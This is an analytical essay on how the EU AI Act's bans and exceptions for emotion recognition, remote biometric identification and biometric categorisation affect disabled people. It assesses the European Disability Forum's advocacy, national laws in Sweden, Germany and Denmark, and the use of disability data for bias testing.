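The Commission wants a narrow reading of the exception for medical and safety reasons. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use emotion recognition to prevent theft. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress is prohibited, as are systems for detecting burnout or depression. An employer may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge performance.

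This strictness protects workers with mental health conditions from employers who claim to be looking after them. Some cases remain unclear. Noori points out that software that predicts imminent violence from a student's voice counts as emotion recognition under the guidelines, which do not specify whether a school may use it. A school could invoke safety, but it would have to show that the system was strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work.

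The case for allowing some emotion recognition is strongest where it helps disabled people. The Commission says that employers and schools may use it to assist autistic people and to improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, for example by helping them understand their colleagues' emotions. Such a tool would be illegal without an exception, because it infers the emotions of other people at work. EDF maintains its position from 2021 and 2023 that these tools should be allowed, but with strong privacy safeguards for the people they observe.

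The law now comes close to that position, but the legal route is awkward. The Commission treats assistive use as use for medical reasons, although describing a colleague's expression to a blind person is not treatment. It also says that therapeutic uses require a CE-marked medical device, but does not make clear whether this applies to assistive tools. If it does, a blind employee could not use a phone app to read colleagues' expressions in meetings unless the developer had it certified.

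National law could also remove the exception. Member states may adopt rules that protect workers better than the AI Act does, and the Commission gives the example of a law against using emotion recognition at work for medical purposes. Because the guidelines classify assistive tools as medical, such a law could deprive disabled employees of support. Disability organisations would need to ask for an explicit exemption.

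### Police and border authorities

EDF mainly criticises the Act for still letting police and migration authorities use emotion recognition on the public. The Act treats these uses as high-risk, but the safeguards do not start until December 2027, and a government can avoid them by invoking national security. Annex III lists polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, so the Act also allows AI lie detectors. Noori attributes the gap to political compromise.

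The Act's own reasoning makes it hard to defend limiting the ban to workplaces and education. Recital 44 cites doubts about whether the technology works, which apply as much at a border as in an office. It also justifies the ban by the imbalance of power in workplaces and education. An asylum seeker has far less power over an immigration officer than most employees have over their employer, and she could be denied protection from persecution because of a wrong result. The Commission expects operators of crowd-screening systems at stadiums to avoid screening the security staff, because they are at work, but spectators have no such protection.

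Disabled people have particular reason to worry about emotion recognition. Shaffer warns that a Deaf person in handcuffs can communicate only with the face and head, which hearing officers may find threatening. Software that labelled those movements as anger would appear to confirm the officers' mistake. The danger is plausible, but Shaffer did not test it with police or police software.

EDF's evidence that European authorities use AI lie detectors is thin. On police use, Noori cites an article by PolyGR, a company that promotes digital polygraphs, and a report on VeriPol, a Spanish system that looked for false statements in the text of crime reports. The Act does not count text analysis as emotion recognition. The source for border use is a 2024 news report that travellers "may be" subjected to an AI lie detector. Outsiders may struggle to find better evidence because the register entries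 for police and migration systems are confidential.

Noori advises disability organisations to campaign for government policies against AI lie detectors in migration. The toolkit assumes that the AI Act prevents member states from banning them by law, but that governments can still decide not to use them. Such a policy would be quicker to obtain than a change to Article 5, but the next government could quickly drop it.

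The toolkit suggests a firmer option. It explains that the AI Act generally does not authorise anyone to use AI, and that police and migration authorities need a legal basis in other EU or national law. Where national law has to provide that basis, a parliament could refuse to create it, or repeal it, without passing a ban. This would also work for the police. EDF's current advice on them asks only for national rules that make them disclose which high-risk systems they use and why, which is much weaker than its 2021 demand.

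## Biometric identification and categorisation

Remote biometric identification means establishing who someone is from a distance, usually by comparing their biometric data with a database. Police mostly use it to match faces from surveillance cameras, but software can also recognise people by their voice, gait or typing rhythm. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups, such as age bands or ethnic origins, without necessarily identifying them. In 2021 EDF asked the EU to ban both. The AI Act bans some uses of each, but neither ban stops software from inferring that someone is disabled.

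### What biometric data can reveal

EDF argued in 2021 that remote identification can expose a person's disability or health without their knowledge, because it may analyse movements and keystrokes as well as faces. For example, if a woman with early Parkinson's disease has told nobody at work, a camera might still pick up changes in her walk, and software that records her typing might pick up a tremor. If an employer or a bank then turned her down, she might never learn why.

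EDF made a similar point about assistive technology, since a website can detect that a visitor uses a screen reader and infer that she has a disability. EDF described an insurer that keeps this information and holds it against her when she applies for a policy. She would find this very difficult to prove. Advertisers could also use the information to target or exclude disabled people.

These dangers are plausible, but a ban on remote identification would address only some of them. Screen reader use is not biometric data, so the ban would not affect the insurer. Software that compares faces in a crowd with photos of wanted people can work without detecting who is disabled. The woman with Parkinson's is more at risk from software that looks for signs of illness, which is closer to categorisation. Identification adds to that risk by attaching her name to the footage, which lets an insurer or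 a benefits office link it to her file.

### From a full ban to Article 5(1)(h)

EDF wanted to stop public and private bodies from identifying people remotely in publicly accessible spaces, online and offline. The Commission had proposed to ban only live identification by the police, with exceptions. EDF complained that this left employers, supermarkets and security firms free to use the technology, and that the police could still film people in a public square and identify them afterwards. It quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had pointed out that later identification is not always less intrusive.

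The full ban that EDF welcomed in Parliament's 2023 position may have been narrower than EDF's wording suggests. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* describes it as a full ban on real-time surveillance, and Parliament did not secure even that in the final deal with the Council.

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Companies may still develop and sell the systems because, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, this ban applies only to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only physical places and does not apply to businesses that try to detect crime on their own behalf. A supermarket may therefore scan customers' faces for known shoplifters if it follows data protection law and, once they apply, the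 high-risk rules. Data protection law can be a serious obstacle. In a case connected to the face-search company Clearview AI, the Dutch data protection authority refused to accept fighting crime as a justification for processing biometric data and imposed a large fine.

EDF got part of what it wanted online from Article 5(1)(e), which prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban may not rule out all police searches of online photos, which the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of Germany's parliament, has proposed allowing. The internet industry association eco called the plan a "blueprint for digital mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images*.

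The police may still use live identification to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects of certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may start without approval and request it within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

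Recital 33 of the Act justifies these exceptions on the ground that a substantial public interest can outweigh the risks. The exception for finding missing people is the hardest for EDF to oppose, because some missing people are disabled. If a man with dementia leaves his care home on a winter night, live identification at the railway station might save his life. EDF's 2021 demand made no exception for such searches.

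### National laws

None of the exceptions applies until a member state passes a law to authorise it. Noori therefore advises EDF's members to campaign with human rights groups for national bans on live identification by the police, which in practice means persuading parliaments not to authorise the exceptions. The toolkit wrongly states that countries wanting to use the exceptions had to legislate by 2 February 2025, the date the ban took effect. Under Article 5(5), which the compliance company Prighter reproduces, a member state "may decide" to authorise live identification, and at least two have done so since that date.

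Sweden's law took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, the police may use the technology only if absolutely necessary and with a permit from a prosecutor or court. They may use it to look for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime, so the man with dementia would not normally qualify. But the statute, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), covers the Security Service as well as the police, and it extends to other kinds of live biometric identification, which could include gait. The law follows gang violence in which shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

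Both chambers of the German parliament passed a new Federal Police Act on 25 September 2026, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The act allows the federal police to use live facial recognition at railway stations and elsewhere in their jurisdiction when there is a particular danger. The search for a kidnapped child came up in the debate as a possible use. Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy complained in DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) that the governing parties had added this power without a public hearing, days before the Bundestag first voted in July.

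Another part of the German law may matter more to disabled people. It allows the federal police to use AI to detect movements that suggest a crime, such as drawing a knife, and helpless people who have fallen onto the tracks. Recognising a movement does not identify anyone, so Article 5(1)(h) does not prohibit it. Clara Bünger, an MP for the Left Party, warned that the software could mistake a frustrated passenger pacing the platform for a pickpocket. An autistic person who paces to stay calm, or someone with involuntary arm movements, could also be wrongly flagged. But the system could save the life of a blind passenger who fell from the platform.

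Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy, so the ban on live identification does not bind it, as Recital 41 confirms. Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use* reports that Danish politicians have nevertheless excluded live use from an agreement that lets the police use facial recognition in investigations. The justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, argued that the police needed the technology to solve serious crimes.

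### Recorded footage, national security and secrecy

In April 2024 EDF, EDRi, Access Now and other organisations contributed to a joint analysis, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Amnesty International, 2024). It repeated EDF's earlier objection that the Act allows the police to identify people from recordings. The coalition considered this as invasive as real-time identification, although lawmakers had assumed that the delay would reduce the harm. It also warned that suspicion of any crime might be enough to permit retrospective identification.

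Extra time helps with accuracy, since an officer who is not chasing someone can check a match more carefully. It does not protect privacy, and recordings let the police look back over months of a person's life. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(10) will require the police to request authorisation within 48 hours for a targeted search of recordings, except when they first identify a potential suspect.

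The coalition also criticised the Act's exemption for systems used solely for national security, under which a government could introduce mass surveillance without the Act's safeguards. Noori accepts in the toolkit that the EU has no power to legislate on national security, but the joint analysis, to which Noori contributed, calls the exemption unjustified under the EU treaties. The two positions are compatible if the objection is only to a blanket exemption. The coalition wanted governments to justify the exemption case by case, and feared that member states had no clear procedure for checking whether a threat was genuine. France led the push for this and other exemptions, according to an investigation cited in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*.

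The coalition also complained that the register entries for police and migration systems are confidential and contain less information than the public ones. Authorities understandably want to hide operational details from suspects, but the public cannot even find out whether an authority uses a particular system. A disability organisation that suspects police software of misidentifying people with facial differences cannot look up whether its own police force has bought that software. Noori's general advice to monitor the database is therefore of little use for policing and migration.

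In 2025 Hungary's government criminalised participation in the Pride parade and threatened to identify participants with facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that thirty-one digital rights organisations raised the case in an open letter to the Commission, and that legal experts considered such use illegal under the AI Act.

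If the police compared live images of the parade with a database, they would break Article 5(1)(h). Marching in a parade is neither a terrorist threat nor one of the serious crimes the Act lists, so no exception would apply. Waiting a few minutes would not evade the ban, because the Act treats near-instant analysis as live. But the ban would not apply if the police stored the footage and analysed it a week later, which Noori calls a significant loophole. The high-risk rules would not yet apply either. A participant with a distinctive limp might be identified even if she covered her face, because software can combine gait with height and any visible facial features.

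Other EU law offers some protection. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Law Enforcement Directive lets the police process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary, and identifying peaceful marchers seems unlikely to meet that test. Noori describes a threat but does not report that the police carried it out. The case therefore shows a gap in the AI Act, but not how often governments use it.

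### Categorisation

EDF wanted a complete ban on biometric categorisation, for reasons largely unrelated to disability. It argued that biometric data cannot reveal a person's sexual orientation or political views, that the practice is ethically dubious, and that it conflicts with the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data.

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits categorising individuals by using their biometric data to infer "race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs", or "sex life or sexual orientation". The list omits disability and health, although it closely follows the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which EDF quoted in 2021 and which includes health. This ban therefore does not stop a company from using a woman's gait to infer that she has Parkinson's.

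Lawmakers may have had a good reason not to adopt EDF's complete ban, which would have prevented doctors from using biometric software to diagnose Parkinson's. But a medical exception, like the one for emotion recognition, would have solved that problem. The AI Act instead classifies inferring a disability from biometric data as a high-risk use, and the GDPR restricts it because the result is health data.

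EDF does not appear to have objected to the omission. The toolkit's chapter on prohibited practices does not discuss Article 5(1)(g). A later chapter lists grouping people by "race or health status" as high-risk but does not mention that the Act now generally bans using biometric data to infer race.

The joint analysis of April 2024 also wrongly states that the Act prohibits biometric categorisation in workplaces and education but allows it for police and migration authorities. Only the ban on emotion recognition is limited to workplaces and education. The ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) applies everywhere, including to the police outside Denmark, although it does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The mistake could discourage people from using their rights. For example, if border officials infer an asylum seeker's religion from her face,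 she can complain that they have broken Article 5.

### Two pieces of evidence

In 2023 the Eticas Foundation tested a facial recognition algorithm on people with Down's syndrome without informing the company that developed it. According to Noori, the algorithm judged some of them to be 16 years younger than they were and others 23 years older. Such errors could deny an adult access to a service or expose a child to unsuitable material.

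The test concerns age estimation, a form of categorisation that Article 5(1)(g) allows. It does not show how often software mistakes one person with Down's syndrome for another, which is the more worrying error when police are looking for a suspect. Noori also does not give the number of participants or the results for people without Down's syndrome. The errors are large, but without this information we cannot tell how much they disadvantage people with Down's syndrome compared with others.

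The toolkit's other example, headed "Facial recognition of protesters", comes from the United Kingdom. Disability News Service reported in 2018 and 2019 that police had admitted passing footage and information about disabled protesters to the department that decides on their benefits. That is alarming, because people who fear losing their income may stay away from protests. But the toolkit does not establish that anyone used facial recognition, and Noori acknowledges that such practices can occur with or without AI. An officer can recognise local campaigners they know without software, but software would make it possible to identify thousands of strangers.

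### Disability data and bias

An organisation needs data about disabled people to repeat a test like Eticas's. Article 4a allows the use of such data without people's consent to look for bias in systems at every risk level, whereas the original AI Act allowed this only for high-risk systems. In June 2026 EDF agreed that organisations must find and correct bias, but objected that the permission applies much more widely than the duty to test, which still falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. It also doubted that a rule against reusing the data would work if nobody checked compliance. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, have likewise warned against normalising the large-scale collection of sensitive data.

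Developers of sign language software need recordings of people's faces and signing, and developers of speech recognition need recordings of atypical voices. EDF does not want companies to take such data without consent or fair payment and then sell the resulting products.

One argument for using the data is that an overall rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for disabled applicants. Suppose recruitment software rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 30 of the 50 who are disabled. It has rejected 60% of disabled applicants and 28% of everyone else, but an employer who does not know which applicants are disabled sees only the overall rate of 30%. Asking for consent may not help much, because people who hide a disability for fear of discrimination are likely to refuse.

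EDF itself made part of this argument in 2021, when it warned that a self-driving car might not recognise a wheelchair user as a pedestrian if the training data included no wheelchairs. It wanted data from disabled people and rejected simulations, such as a sighted person wearing a blindfold. The 2026 briefing adds that synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data, can reproduce the biases of the original. If simulated and synthetic data are both unreliable, developers need real data, and EDF wants disabled people to provide it voluntarily and on fair terms.

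That could work well for sign language software, because a developer can recruit and pay signers. It works less well for an employer checking past decisions, since new volunteers cannot show how the software treated the people who applied. Independent checks on how that employer uses the data would address more of EDF's concerns than a consent requirement that left the bias hidden.
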